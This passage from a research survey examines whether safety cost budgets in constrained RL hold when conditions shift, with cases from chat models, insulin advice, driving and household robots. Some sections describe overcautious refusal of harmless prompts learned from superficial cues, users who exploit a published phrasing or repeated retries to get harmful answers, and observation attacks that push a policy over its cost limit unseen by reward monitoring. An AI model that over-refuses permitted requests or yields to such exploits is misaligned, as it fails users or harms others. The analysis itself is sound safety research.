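The policy in the chat example complies with 20% of hazardous prompts, which make up 10% of all prompts. If hazardous prompts rise to 50% of traffic and the policy stays the same, average cost rises from 0.02 to 0.10, five times the budget. Meeting the budget would then require 4% compliance and a multiplier of about 9.2.

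A shift can also make a policy needlessly strict, as Tomashevskiy points out in the paper on forecasted constraints. If hazardous prompts fell to 5% of traffic, average cost would be 0.01, and the policy could comply twice as often without exceeding the budget.

Two bounds limit how far cost can rise. Let p(x) and q(x) be the probabilities of prompt x in training and in use, and let c̄(x) be the average cost of the policy's responses to x. The change in average cost is

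J_q − J_p = Σ ( q(x) − p(x) )·c̄(x)

If costs lie between 0 and C_max, this sum is largest when every prompt that became more common has cost C_max and every other prompt has cost zero. The increase is then C_max times the total-variation distance between p and q, which is the amount of probability that must move to turn p into q. In the example, 0.4 of the probability moves from harmless to hazardous prompts and C_max is 1, so the average cost can rise by at most 0.4, to 0.42. Reaching that bound would require the model to comply with all the extra hazardous prompts, but it refuses most of them, so the actual average cost is only 0.10.

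The other bound uses the density ratio q(x)/p(x), which measures how much more common a prompt has become. If ρ is the largest ratio for any prompt and no cost is negative, then

J_q = Σ p(x)·( q(x)/p(x) )·c̄(x) ≤ ρ·J_p

Hazardous prompts have become five times as common, so average cost can be at most 5 × 0.02 = 0.10. This bound is exact because only hazardous prompts have any cost.

Learned costs can be negative, however. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* assumes a range from −C_max to C_max. Suppose responses to hazardous prompts have an average cost of 9 and all other responses have a cost of −1. With 10% hazardous prompts, the average is zero, which meets a budget of zero. At 50%, hazardous prompts are five times as common, and five times zero is still zero, but the average cost is 4. The ratio bound fails because replacing every ratio with the largest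 one gives the safe responses too much weight, so their negative costs offset the positive costs of the harmful ones.

Adding a constant to make every cost non-negative makes the bound valid again. In this case, adding 1 gives 5 × 1 − 1 = 4, which is exact again. But a developer who knows only that scores lie between −20 and 20 has to add 20, and the bound becomes 5 × 20 − 20 = 80, four times the highest possible score. The total-variation bound still holds with negative costs if the full range of the scores, here 40, replaces C_max.

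Neither bound is useful for prompts that had zero probability in training. Suppose a tenth of the traffic arrives in a language that no training prompt used. The density ratio is infinite, and the total-variation bound assumes the worst possible response to each of those prompts. The measured training cost contains no information about how the policy answers them.

Other statistical guarantees have the same weakness. *When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) discusses conformal prediction, which uses past prediction errors to draw a region that should contain, say, a pedestrian's next position with a chosen probability. A vehicle that avoids these regions is safe with that probability only if pedestrians behave as they did in the data.

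### How small changes in dynamics add up

Agents that take many steps also face changed dynamics. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Mismatch* (Sun, He and colleagues, 2024) lists three causes: environments that change over time, simulators that differ from reality, and deliberate attacks.

The standard bound for this case is the simulation lemma, which *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) proves in terms of total variation. Let ε be the largest total-variation change in where any single step leads, C_max the largest cost per step, and Δ the largest resulting change in expected future cost from any state. Total future cost is always between 0 and C_max/(1 − γ), so a change in the next step's outcome can add at most γ·ε·C_max/(1 − γ). The agent then continues under the new dynamics, which can add at most γΔ. Therefore

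Δ ≤ γ·ε·C_max / (1 − γ) + γΔ

and moving γΔ to the left gives

Δ ≤ γ·ε·C_max / (1 − γ)²

At γ = 0.99, the bound multiplies ε by 9,900.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that the lemma exaggerates large changes because it can count more than 100% of the probability as having gone astray. Tracking how much of the original probability remains after each step gives

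Δ ≤ C_max·[ 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε)) ]

The table compares the two bounds at γ = 0.99 and C_max = 1, where total cost can never exceed 100.

| Change per step | Simulation lemma | Lobel and Parr |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 0.1% | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 1% | 99 | 49.7 |
| 2% | 198 | 66.4 |

Lobel and Parr also give a two-state example that reaches their bound exactly. A version with costs would be a robot that never falls in training but has a 0.1% chance of falling at each step on a new floor. Once it falls, it stays down, blocking a doorway and incurring a cost of 1 at every step. The chance that it has fallen is 9.5% after 100 steps and 63% after 1,000. Its expected discounted cost rises from 0 to 9.0, although each step is almost the same as in training.

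Total variation is a poor measure for some physical changes. If a robot's wheels always carry it one centimetre further than in simulation, it never lands in quite the same place, so ε is 1 and both bounds are useless. As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, use the Wasserstein distance instead, which takes account of how far apart the outcomes are. They bound the real cost by

simulated cost + γ·L_C / (1 − γ) × (average Wasserstein distance)

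The average covers only the states and actions that the policy reaches in simulation. L_C is a Lipschitz constant, which limits how quickly expected future cost can change as the state changes. If that cost changes by at most 0.5 per metre, the extra centimetre adds at most 99 × 0.5 × 0.01, or about 0.5. At the top of a staircase, a centimetre can change the expected future cost far more, which makes L_C large. As and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows L_C or the true distance without data from the real system.

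Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, bounds the probability of a violation rather than the average cost:

P(violation) ≤ α + L·δ

Here α is the probability of a violation under the old conditions, δ is the distance between the old and new conditions, and L is how sensitive violations are to that distance. The conditions, or context, might include traffic density and how aggressively other drivers behave. With α = 2%, L = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the limit is 7%. The lemma assumes that the dynamics and the safety cost change smoothly with context, in the Lipschitz sense.

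The paper gives only a proof sketch and does not estimate L, so the result describes how risk could grow but does not predict an actual violation rate. L may also hide the accumulation over steps, which the simulation lemma makes explicit. If each step can go wrong with probability proportional to δ, an agent has many chances to go wrong before it reaches a given state, and L must be large enough to cover them all.

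### When the policy has learned a superficial cue

Developers can't calculate the probability of every prompt, so they compare broad categories, such as hazardous and harmless. This assumes that the policy responds to hazardous prompts the same way in deployment as in training. That assumption may fail if the policy learned to recognise danger by a superficial cue.

Suppose 99% of hazardous training prompts contain an alarming word. The policy complies with 19.2% of these and with all of the remaining 1%, so overall compliance is still 20% and average cost is 0.02. Treating the rare prompts like the others would improve the training objective by less than 0.002, so training does little to correct the mistake. If users later make the same requests without alarming words, the policy complies every time and average cost rises to 0.10. Hazardous prompts still make up 10% of traffic, so a developer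 who compares the share of prompts in each category sees no shift.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) analyses this problem for rewards. In its example, a mouse searches mazes for cheese, which is nearly always in the top-left corner during training. A mouse that goes to the corner does almost as well as one that looks for cheese. The paper scales total reward to lie between 0 and 1 and assumes that training finds a policy within ε of the best. If the cue (here, the corner) and the true goal conflict in at most a fraction ε of training situations, some policy within ε of the best in training follows the cue in deployment. This policy can lose a lot of reward if conflicts are common there. The theorem shows that such a policy exists, but not that training will produce it.

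Experiments on refusals suggest that language models pick up such cues. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on refusals that opened with a stock apology. The model then refused to explain how to blow up a balloon and complied with only 39% of harmless XSTest prompts that sounded dangerous. When the training responses kept the explanation but dropped the apology, compliance rose to 71%, with little loss of safety on harmful prompts.

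In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) removed the harmful intent from training prompts but kept the rest of the wording. For example, a request to break into a filing cabinet became one about retrieving documents from it legally. A model fine-tuned on a mixture of refusals and ordinary instructions refused 71% of these harmless versions, up from 4% before fine-tuning. Rewording them to be less like the originals cut refusals to 45%.

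These models were too cautious, but a model that refuses because of familiar wording may also comply with a dangerous request in unfamiliar wording. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 115 requests, each worded five ways, that could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose. On average, the models responded safely to all five wordings for 53% of the requests and to only some of the wordings for 25%.

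None of these experiments tested a harm budget. But a budget does not push a policy to use the real signs of danger rather than a cue that predicts measured cost equally well in training. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* argues that the Safe RLHF cost model reacts to trigger words rather than meaning, in which case those words could be such a cue.

### When users look for violations

A constraint on average cost gives little protection against people who choose prompts to cause violations. Suppose the chat model always complies with hazardous requests that use one phrasing, which appears in one in 1,000 hazardous training prompts. These prompts add 0.0001 to average cost, or 0.5% of the budget. If someone publishes the phrasing and everyone with a hazardous request adopts it, average cost rises to 0.10. The phrasing has become 1,000 times as common, so the ratio bound on average cost is 20, which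 is uninformative because the highest possible cost is 1.

Users can also retry a refused prompt. If the model complies with a hazardous prompt 20% of the time and each attempt is independent, ten attempts have an 89% chance of producing at least one harmful answer.

Liu and colleagues studied attackers who alter what an agent observes. An attacker can pick the observations that lead to the highest cost or, less obviously, those that lead to the highest reward. The second attack works because any policy with a higher reward than the best feasible policy must exceed the cost limit, so an attack that raises the best feasible policy's reward also makes it unsafe. An operator who monitors only reward would see nothing wrong. A user who rewords a hazardous question to get the most helpful answer does something similar, without necessarily intending harm.

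The extra cost caused by altered observations can be bounded when the policy responds smoothly to its observations. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.99, the highest cost per step is 1, and an altered observation can change the policy's action probabilities by at most 0.1% in total variation. The bound still allows about 28 points of extra discounted cost, out of a possible 100.

The table lists what a developer would need to know to limit each kind of failure, including the cost model failure discussed earlier.

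| What changes | Example | What the developer needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Mix of familiar prompts | More hazardous requests | The new mix, and the policy's cost on each kind |
| Kinds of prompt | A language absent from training | The policy's cost on samples of the new kind |
| Dynamics | A slippery floor | The size of the change wherever the policy goes |
| Link between cue and danger | Hazardous requests without alarming words | How the policy acts when the two conflict |
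| Who chooses the prompts | A published phrasing that always works | The worst prompt a user could find |
| Link between score and harm | A harmful style that scores as safe | An independent measure of harm |

### Why a deployed policy does not correct itself

In an ordinary PPO-Lagrangian or Safe RLHF system, training adjusts the multiplier λ in response to cost. The developer then deploys the policy without λ, so the policy receives no signal when its average cost goes over budget. A chat model also answers each prompt without seeing the rest of the traffic, so it can't tell whether hazardous prompts make up 10% or 50% of it, even though the compliance rate that meets the budget depends on that share.

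The exception is a policy that takes λ as an input and keeps updating it during use, as in the patrol task of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues. *Multi-agent assignment via state augmented reinforcement learning* (2024) applies the same idea to several agents that divide tasks among themselves. If the chat model worked this way with η = 40, the first update after the shift to 50% hazardous prompts would raise λ from 7.39 to about 10.6 and cut compliance to 1%. Later updates would lower λ towards 9.2 and raise compliance to 4%.

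## Did constraints hold under new conditions in robots, vehicles and medical control?

In simulated tests, constrained policies usually missed their safety targets when conditions changed. They were still generally safer than policies trained without constraints, but few experiments compared the two under the same change. The changes ranged from a new patient's metabolism to different colours in a room.

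### Insulin advice for new patients

Kwon and colleagues simulated an agent that every five minutes advises people with diabetes on whether to eat and how much insulin to take. Their simulator covers type 1 diabetes with an insulin pump, type 2 with a pump and type 2 without one. For each condition, it includes ten virtual children, ten adolescents and ten adults, who differ in weight, insulin sensitivity and how fast they absorb food. The agent receives only glucose readings and a record of recent meals and insulin.

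The researchers compared eight algorithms: PPO-Lagrangian, TRPO-Lagrangian, FOCOPS, RCPO, CPO, CRPO, PCPO and CUP. TRPO-Lagrangian and FOCOPS differ from PPO-Lagrangian mainly in how they calculate each policy update. CRPO switches between raising reward and cutting cost. PCPO and CUP improve the policy and then project it back towards the budget.

Each policy learned from a single patient in one-day episodes, for a total of about 48 simulated years. The cost rose when glucose became dangerously low or high, and the limit was 100 per episode. The researchers then tested each policy for seven days, without further training, on the other nine patients of the same age group and condition.

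They report two clinical measures, averaged over all the groups. Time in range is the percentage of time that glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL. The risk index rises as glucose moves away from a safe level and weighs low glucose more heavily. The targets were time in range above 80% and a risk index below 5.

| Algorithm | Time in range: training patient | Time in range: new patients | Risk index: training patient | Risk index: new patients |
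|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUP | 89.4% | 77.7% | 3.27 | 5.88 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1% | 75.4% | 3.50 | 6.27 |
| CPO | 87.3% | 76.7% | 4.09 | 5.72 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 85.3% | 75.2% | 4.07 | 6.23 |
| CRPO | 84.9% | 74.5% | 4.12 | 6.14 |
| RCPO | 83.0% | 74.1% | 4.70 | 6.40 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 82.8% | 74.4% | 4.80 | 6.60 |
| PCPO | 36.7% | 38.8% | 20.34 | 19.97 |

Seven algorithms met both targets on the training patient and missed both on new patients. With PPO-Lagrangian, new patients spent about 2.4 more hours a day outside the safe range. The choice among these seven made little difference, since they all ended between 74% and 78%.

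PCPO failed even on the training patient, and its results barely changed on new patients because it had learned so little. A small gap between training and test results is therefore a sign of safety only if the training result was good.

The clinical targets differ from the cost budget. The study shows that cost and the risk index are related, but it does not report whether average cost on new patients exceeded 100 a day. The reward also favoured actions that lowered predicted glucose risk, so the decline reflects both lower reward and poorer constraint satisfaction.

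### How far does training on one patient explain the gap?

Training on one patient probably explains much of the gap, because nothing in that training rewards a policy for learning dynamics that hold for other patients. Kwon and colleagues chose this design because real patient data are scarce, though they argue that it forces a policy to learn general dynamics. The longer test does not explain the gap, because the scores for the training patient also cover seven days.

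Suppose one unit of insulin lowers the training patient's glucose by 50 mg/dL. The policy learns to give two units at a reading of 200, which lowers glucose to 100. In a new patient whose glucose falls by 70 per unit, the same dose lowers it to 60, which is dangerously low. The training constraint does not discourage this dose, because its cost in training was zero.

The researchers describe the gap as a structural limitation of enforcing constraints in training. Their experiment supports only the narrower conclusion that a constraint met on one patient often fails on others. Testing the broader claim would require training policies on several patients to see whether the gap shrinks. It would also require training a policy on each test patient, since some may be harder to control than the training patient under any policy. The study didn't include unconstrained policies, so it can't show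 whether the constraint helped new patients at all.

### What the predictive shield added

Kwon and colleagues then added a shield that checks the policy's proposed actions at run time. At each decision, it pairs the policy's most likely insulin doses with every meal size and predicts the patient's glucose over the next two hours. If the predicted glucose falls below 80 mg/dL or exceeds an upper threshold, the shield subtracts 5, 10 or 15 from the logarithm of that action's probability. Subtracting 10 divides the action's odds by about 22,000, which discourages the action without ruling it out.

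If glucose is below 60, the shield pushes the agent to recommend carbohydrate and no insulin. Between 60 and 80, the shield switches the prediction off because small errors in that range caused repeated, unnecessary corrections.

The shield's main advantage is that its prediction model adjusts to each patient's recent history, while the policy stays fixed. The table shows the shield's effect on PPO-Lagrangian, with the change from the unshielded policy in brackets. Variability is the standard deviation of glucose divided by its mean.

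| Condition | Time in range | Risk index | Variability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 85.6% (+8.1) | 3.96 (−1.79) | 29.2% (−3.2) |
| Type 2 with pump | 93.0% (+14.2) | 2.70 (−2.38) | 25.0% (−5.5) |
| Type 2 without pump | 81.8% (+4.5) | 4.91 (−1.08) | 33.3% (+4.4) |

With the shield, PPO-Lagrangian met both clinical targets in every condition. The 13–14% gains reported in the paper's abstract come only from type 2 diabetes with a pump. The average gain over the three conditions was 8.9 points for PPO-Lagrangian and 7.8 for CPO.

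The shield could not correct a bad policy. PCPO's time in range stayed between 35% and 45%, because the shield only reweights the policy's proposed actions. For patients without a pump, glucose also became more variable under PPO-Lagrangian, RCPO and TRPO-Lagrangian. The researchers think emergency meals caused this by raising glucose suddenly.

A simpler shield with fixed rules often did harm. When used with PPO-Lagrangian for type 1 diabetes, it reduced low-glucose events from 13.3% to 3.5% but increased high-glucose events from 2.0% to 14.2%. The risk index rose from 5.5 to 9.4.

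The predictive shield has a theorem showing that if the model overestimates glucose by no more than ε with probability at least 1 − α, any action the shield permits at a threshold of 70 + ε keeps glucose above 70 mg/dL with at least that probability. The threshold of 80 allows an ε of 10. The model's typical error was 4.4 mg/dL in its main accuracy test, but in a separate test on unseen patients the average error ranged from about 8 for adults with type 2 diabetes to 30 for children with type 1, so a margin of 10 is too small to guarantee much for those children.

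These results also assume that patients follow all the advice. In a separate test where patients followed half the advice, the shield's gain for PPO-Lagrangian fell only from 5.6 points to 5.0, but its gain for CRPO fell from 9.2 to 2.9. The researchers acknowledge that unannounced meals or acute stress could invalidate the predictions. The shield also made the simulation about 40 times slower, which matters less for a system that makes a decision every five minutes than for one that drives a car.

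### Driving in ordinary and synthetic scenes

Girgis and colleagues tested their constrained version of GRPO on NAVSIM-v2, a driving benchmark built from recorded scenes. They used a three-billion-parameter vision-language model that plans four seconds of driving at a time. After training it to imitate human drivers, they fine-tuned it with reinforcement learning on about 11,000 further scenes. The reward favoured progress, comfort and lane keeping. Three constraints required the car to avoid at-fault collisions, stay on the drivable area and drive in the correct direction, each in 99% of scenes.

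The test used 450 real scenes that the model had not seen before and 5,462 synthetic ones. The synthetic scenes start the car in a poor position or at a bad angle, so it has to recover from a mistake. The table gives the percentage of scenes in which the car obeyed each rule, with real scenes before the slash and synthetic scenes after it.

| Training | No at-fault collision | On drivable area | Correct direction |
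|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, fixed weights | 93.2 / 77.8 | 76.5 / 73.1 | 97.1 / 83.1 |
| GRPO, no reward after a violation | 89.7 / 74.9 | 80.0 / 75.9 | 94.7 / 82.9 |
| PPO, no reward after a violation | 94.4 / 79.4 | 73.1 / 72.7 | 94.5 / 85.5 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 98.6 / 89.5 | 89.1 / 81.2 | 99.4 / 91.2 |
| Constrained GRPO | 95.7 / 85.3 | 92.8 / 83.0 | 98.9 / 89.7 |

The fixed-weight row shows the safest of four versions, with weights chosen after examining how the imitation model drove.

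Constrained GRPO missed the 99% collision target by 3.3 points on ordinary scenes and lost another 10.4 points on synthetic ones, so most of its shortfall appeared under the shift. PPO-Lagrangian scored 98.6% on ordinary scenes. With 450 scenes, chance could explain that 0.4-point gap, so nearly all of its shortfall on synthetic scenes came from the shift.

On the drivable-area rule, by contrast, PPO-Lagrangian missed the 99% target by 9.9 points on ordinary scenes and lost only 7.9 more on synthetic ones. More than half of the shortfall on synthetic scenes was therefore present before the shift, so comparing only the synthetic result with the target would overstate the shift's effect.

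The training curves for Constrained GRPO show the drivable-area constraint reaching its target, but the policy obeyed the constraint in only 92.8% of ordinary test scenes. Some of these failures may reflect a distribution shift, because the benchmark selects difficult scenes for this test.

The 99% target may also be unattainable on the synthetic scenes. A rule-based planner with privileged information about its surroundings avoided at-fault collisions in 88.1% of these scenes and stayed on the drivable area in 90.6%. If no driver could recover from some of the starting positions, constrained training could not reach the target.

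Both constrained methods obeyed every rule more often than the unconstrained baselines, on both ordinary and synthetic scenes. On synthetic scenes, Constrained GRPO caused collisions in 14.7% of cases and PPO-Lagrangian in 10.5%, compared with 22.2% for fixed weights. The versions with hard gates, which received no reward after any violation, also did badly. Girgis and colleagues attribute this to the loss of learning signal that hard gates can cause.

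Reinforcement learning with fixed weights instead of a learned multiplier also undid some of the safety the model had gained from imitating people. Before reinforcement learning, the model avoided collisions in 95.3% of ordinary scenes and stayed on the drivable area in 78.9%. All four fixed-weight versions did worse on both measures. Constrained GRPO barely improved collision avoidance but greatly improved how often the model stayed on the drivable area.

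Constrained policies were safer partly because they made less progress along the route. On ordinary scenes, the progress score was 0.89 with fixed weights, 0.80 with Constrained GRPO and 0.72 with PPO-Lagrangian. The results don't include the spread between training runs, so the ranking of the two constrained methods is uncertain.

### SafeVLA and changes in appearance

Vision-language-action models take camera images and a written instruction and output a robot's movements. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) points out that unsafe exploration has physical consequences when training these models, unlike in text generation. Researchers have so far applied constrained training to them mainly in simulation.

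In *SafeVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a household robot model with a CMDP and a Lagrange multiplier. The robot had to find objects, pick them up, or do both, in simulated homes with hazards such as blind spots, fragile objects and dangerous equipment. The cost was the total safety violations in an episode. Across the three tasks, average cost was 84% lower than for FLaRe, a version fine-tuned for task success alone, and the success rate was slightly higher.

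For the object-finding task, the researchers set the budget at 2.32, a fifth of FLaRe's cost at the end of training. They then changed the colours, lighting and materials in the test scenes.

| Test scenes | Average cost | Compared with the budget of 2.32 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1.85 | 20% under | 86.5% |
| New lighting | 2.49 | 7% over | 83.3% |
| New materials | 2.98 | 29% over | 83.9% |
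| New colours | 3.10 | 33% over | 80.4% |
| All three changes | 3.21 | 38% over | 81.7% |

The robot exceeded its budget under every change, even though the rooms and the laws of motion stayed the same. Zhang and colleagues describe the safety behaviour as generalising robustly. That is reasonable when compared with FLaRe, which had a cost of 12.36 in unchanged scenes, but not when judged against the budget. They don't report how FLaRe performed under the same changes in appearance.

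A stricter limit might have left enough room for the cost to rise. When the researchers trained with a limit of 1.16, the measured cost was 1.16 and the success rate fell to 82%. If all three changes raised that cost by the same proportion as before, it would reach about 2.0, still below 2.32. This is a guess, because they reported results for altered scenes only for the policy trained with the looser limit.

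One test did compare constrained and unconstrained policies under the same shift, using unfamiliar goals and instructions to make almost every task fail. The constrained robot's average cost was 2.20. FLaRe, the unconstrained policy, averaged 71.68 because it kept colliding with things as it searched. SPOC, the model before reinforcement learning, averaged 14.63. An unconstrained robot that can't finish its task may keep acting dangerously, and constrained training nearly eliminated this behaviour.

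The training scenes mattered as much as the constraint. When the researchers trained the robot with the same method in simple one-room homes without the special hazards, its cost in the full test was 5.01, more than twice the budget. FLaRe trained with a simple penalty on unsafe behaviour did slightly better, with a cost of 4.75. This resembles the single-patient problem in the diabetes study, but here the comparison with richer training scenes shows how much the training conditions contributed.

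*VLSA* (2025) argues that methods like SafeVLA treat safety as a soft objective and have no explicit mechanism for enforcing limits when the robot acts. SafeVLA's results under changed appearance support this concern. *VLSA* proposes adding a constraint layer at run time, without retraining the model.

### ShieldVLA and SafeDojo

Tayal and Nambi (2026), in *ShieldVLA*, replace the sum of costs with the worst moment of an episode. Let ℓ(s) be a safety margin that is positive in a safe state and negative in an unsafe one. The best margin the robot can preserve from state s is

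V(s) = max over π of min over t of γ^t ℓ(s_t)

If the safety value V(s) is negative, every policy eventually breaks the limit. A network learns to estimate this value for each action. During training, if the policy's chosen action seems safe, the policy learns from reward alone. Otherwise it learns only to increase the safety value. The method still adjusts a multiplier against a cost budget, but it affects only updates for actions that seem unsafe.

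A separate vision-language model scores each image for signs of danger, such as how close the nearest obstacle is. The program calibrates the scores with one safe-or-unsafe label per episode, so nobody has to label every frame by hand. Despite the method's name, the robot has no shield at run time.

The paper reports a safety cost 57% lower than SafeVLA's on average over five tasks. But the reductions in its main results range from 21% to 74% and average about 47%, or 55% if the five costs are added up before comparing. The success rate, which counts only episodes that reach the goal without any violation, rose by 0.13 on average.

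Separating reward from safety may also explain only a small part of the lower cost. In one navigation task, SafeVLA had a cost of 14.6 and ShieldVLA 6.9. An ordinary Lagrangian penalty that used ShieldVLA's safety estimates had a cost of 7.8, so most of the reduction did not require the separation. The separation mainly improved the success rate, from 33% to 54%.

Tayal and Nambi tested both methods with colours and lighting that had not appeared in training. The table gives average costs on three tasks.

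| Task and method | Training appearance | New colours | New lighting | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TurtleBot navigation, SafeVLA | 14.6 | 22.6 | 22.7 | 22.7 |
| TurtleBot navigation, ShieldVLA | 6.9 | 7.8 | 5.7 | 10.7 |
| Household navigation, SafeVLA | 1.82 | 3.42 | 2.33 | 3.27 |
| Household navigation, ShieldVLA | 1.44 | 1.17 | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| Household fetching, SafeVLA | 8.98 | 15.1 | 8.33 | 12.66 |
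| Household fetching, ShieldVLA | 5.50 | 6.20 | 6.33 | 7.18 |

ShieldVLA had the lower cost in every comparison. On TurtleBot navigation, though, both methods' costs rose by 55% when colours and lighting changed together, so ShieldVLA's advantage there came from its lower cost before the change. In household navigation, ShieldVLA's cost fell under every change.

The researchers suggest that the safety network becomes more cautious in unfamiliar scenes and steers the robot towards recovery sooner. But that network guides only training, and the tested robot runs the policy alone, so this can't explain how the robot behaves in new conditions. The policy may simply have learned to keep further from hazards, which would give it more margin for perception errors.

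SafeVLA's results on TurtleBot navigation also weaken the case that constrained training always keeps its advantage. Its cost with new lighting was 22.7, slightly higher than an unconstrained model's 22.2 with the training appearance. The unconstrained model might have done worse with new lighting, but the researchers did not report that test.

*SafeDojo* (2026) trains the robot model on costs predicted by a video world model, which generates what the robot would see after a proposed sequence of actions. The robot can then learn from simulated accidents instead of real ones. However, the budget applies to predicted costs, so if the world model mispredicts what will happen in an unfamiliar room, the policy's real costs can exceed the budget even when its predicted costs do not.

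### Safer than unconstrained training, but over budget

In the few direct comparisons, constrained training usually produced a safer policy than unconstrained training under the same shift. The constrained driving policy was safer on all three rules in synthetic scenes, and the constrained robot policy was safer by a factor of more than 30 on impossible household tasks. The other robot results are weaker evidence because they compare a constrained robot in new conditions with an unconstrained one in familiar conditions. The diabetes study does not address this question.

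The stated budget usually did not hold under new conditions. On synthetic driving scenes, Constrained GRPO caused collisions almost 15 times as often as its target allowed, and PPO-Lagrangian more than 10 times as often. SafeVLA exceeded its object-finding budget under all four changes in appearance. Its cost of 2.20 on impossible tasks was below that budget, but the researchers had set the budget for different tasks.

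Both answers can be true because a policy can keep useful habits, such as braking early or avoiding fragile objects, while its violation rate rises. Saying that a policy stays within its violation budget is a much more exact claim than saying it has kept those habits, and constrained training tends to leave little margin below the budget. A developer who wants to state a violation rate for a new hospital, road or home therefore has to measure it there, even if constrained training has made the system safer overall.

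## Did safety training hold on unfamiliar prompts in language models?

Safety training usually made language models less harmful on unfamiliar prompts, but how much harm remained depended heavily on the prompts and on who judged the responses. Most of this evidence comes from training without a harm budget.

### Safe RLHF and RAD on HarmBench

Chittepu and colleagues tested their Safe RLHF and RAD models on HarmBench, a benchmark of adversarial requests covering many kinds of harm. RAD compares a model's whole distribution of costs with the reference model's. The researchers had not used HarmBench to train any model, including the reward and cost models, or to choose which versions to test. For each prompt, GPT-4o-mini picked the less harmful of two models' responses or declared a tie.

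Safe RLHF won 68.1% of comparisons with the model it started from, tied 20.4% and lost 11.5%, so its training helped on new prompts. The table shows RAD's results, averaged over three training runs, with the spread between runs after the ± sign. The last four rows use different formulas that all give more weight to higher costs.

| RAD weighting | Against starting model: win / lose | Against Safe RLHF: win / lose |
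|---|---|---|
| Equal | 67.1% / 25.1% | 38.0 ± 6.9% / 39.8 ± 8.4% |
| Near a single quantile | 76.6% / 12.7% | 39.6 ± 10.6% / 31.8 ± 9.7% |
| CVaR | 72.9% / 11.4% | 28.6 ± 7.8% / 24.9 ± 6.6% |
| Linear | 75.3% / 12.4% | 34.2 ± 2.8% / 28.9 ± 13.4% |
| Wang | 67.3% / 19.3% | 24.7 ± 1.7% / 25.5 ± 8.1% |
| Exponential | 74.7% / 12.7% | 28.0 ± 6.1% / 19.9 ± 2.2% |
| Power | 71.0% / 14.1% | 30.4 ± 2.0% / 20.7 ± 2.7% |

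Five of the six versions that emphasise high costs beat Safe RLHF more often than they lost to it. The power version had the clearest lead, at 9.7 points. The linear version led by 5.3 points, but its losses varied by 13.4 points between runs, so that lead could easily be due to chance.

Results on familiar prompts did not reliably predict results on unfamiliar ones. The CVaR version was the safest on BeaverTails, which supplied the training data, but it led Safe RLHF by only 3.7 points on HarmBench. The equal-weights version nearly matched Safe RLHF on BeaverTails, but on HarmBench it lost to the starting model more than twice as often as Safe RLHF did.

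### Why a win rate can't show that a budget held

A judge who picks the less harmful of two responses does not measure how harmful either one is. Suppose every response from the starting model had a cost of +10 and every response from the trained model had a cost of +4. The trained model would win every comparison, but all its responses would still be harmful. Two models whose responses all had a cost of −12 would tie every time, although both would be very safe.

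The budget for Safe RLHF in this experiment was an average cost of −10. Chittepu and colleagues report comparisons on HarmBench but no average cost, so it is unknown whether Safe RLHF met the budget there.

HarmBench contains only harmful requests, and average cost rises with the share of hazardous prompts even when the policy's behaviour stays the same. The chat model from the earlier examples would therefore have an average cost of 0.20 on such a benchmark, ten times its budget. To check whether its behaviour has changed, a developer has to compare its compliance on hazardous training prompts with its compliance on hazardous benchmark prompts.

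### Harm categories that training barely covered

In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) studied safety training with DPO, which has no cost budget. They started from three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters with their built-in safeguards removed, so that any safe behaviour had to come from the new training. Before training, these models gave harmful responses to about 85% of prompts on average across the AdvBench, SorryBench and HEx-PHI benchmarks. Ordinary DPO cut this to 23.5%.

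The researchers first had to filter the training data. In PKU-SafeRLHF, the preferred response is only the safer of the two, and GPT-4o-mini judged 82.2% of the preferred responses unsafe. The researchers kept only pairs with a safe preferred response and an unsafe rejected one, which left 10,931 of the 92,840 pairs in their two source datasets.

They then used GPT-4o-mini to assign every prompt to a harm category. Categories that each made up less than 5% of the training data accounted for 14% of training prompts but 39% of test prompts. The table gives the harmful-response rates for these two groups and for five individual categories. The curriculum is the researchers' own training method.

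| Harm category | Share of training prompts | Share of test prompts | Harmful after DPO | Harmful after curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All under-represented | 14% | 39% | 29.7% | 7.5% |
| All well-represented | 86% | 61% | 16.5% | 4.4% |
| Malware and cyberattacks | 2.1% | 11.8% | 24.2% | 3.8% |
| Fraud and deception | 2.5% | 6.4% | 36.2% | 4.5% |
| Unqualified professional advice | 1.3% | 3.2% | 42.3% | 18.7% |
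| Illegal activity | 26.1% | 24.8% | 21.6% | 2.6% |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 27.4% | 17.3% | 7.1% | 1.4% |

After ordinary DPO, harmful responses were almost twice as common in the under-represented categories as in the others. But the change in the mix of prompts between training and testing explains little of the total harm. At the rates in the table, the DPO models would respond harmfully to about 22% of test prompts, compared with about 18% if the two groups had the same shares as in training. Factors other than coverage also affected harm. Illegal activity made up a quarter of the training prompts, yet more than a fifth of responses in that category were harmful. Child sexual abuse made up only 0.9% of training prompts, yet the models gave no harmful responses in that category.

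The test prompts differed from the training prompts in other ways too. A simple classifier could tell the two apart with an AUC of at least 0.96, while its AUC for two halves of the training data was about 0.5, no better than chance. The AUC doesn't show how much harm the difference causes. Measuring that would require the rate of harmful responses to held-out prompts from the training data, but on those prompts the researchers mainly tested whether a model assigned a higher probability to the safe response than to the unsafe one.

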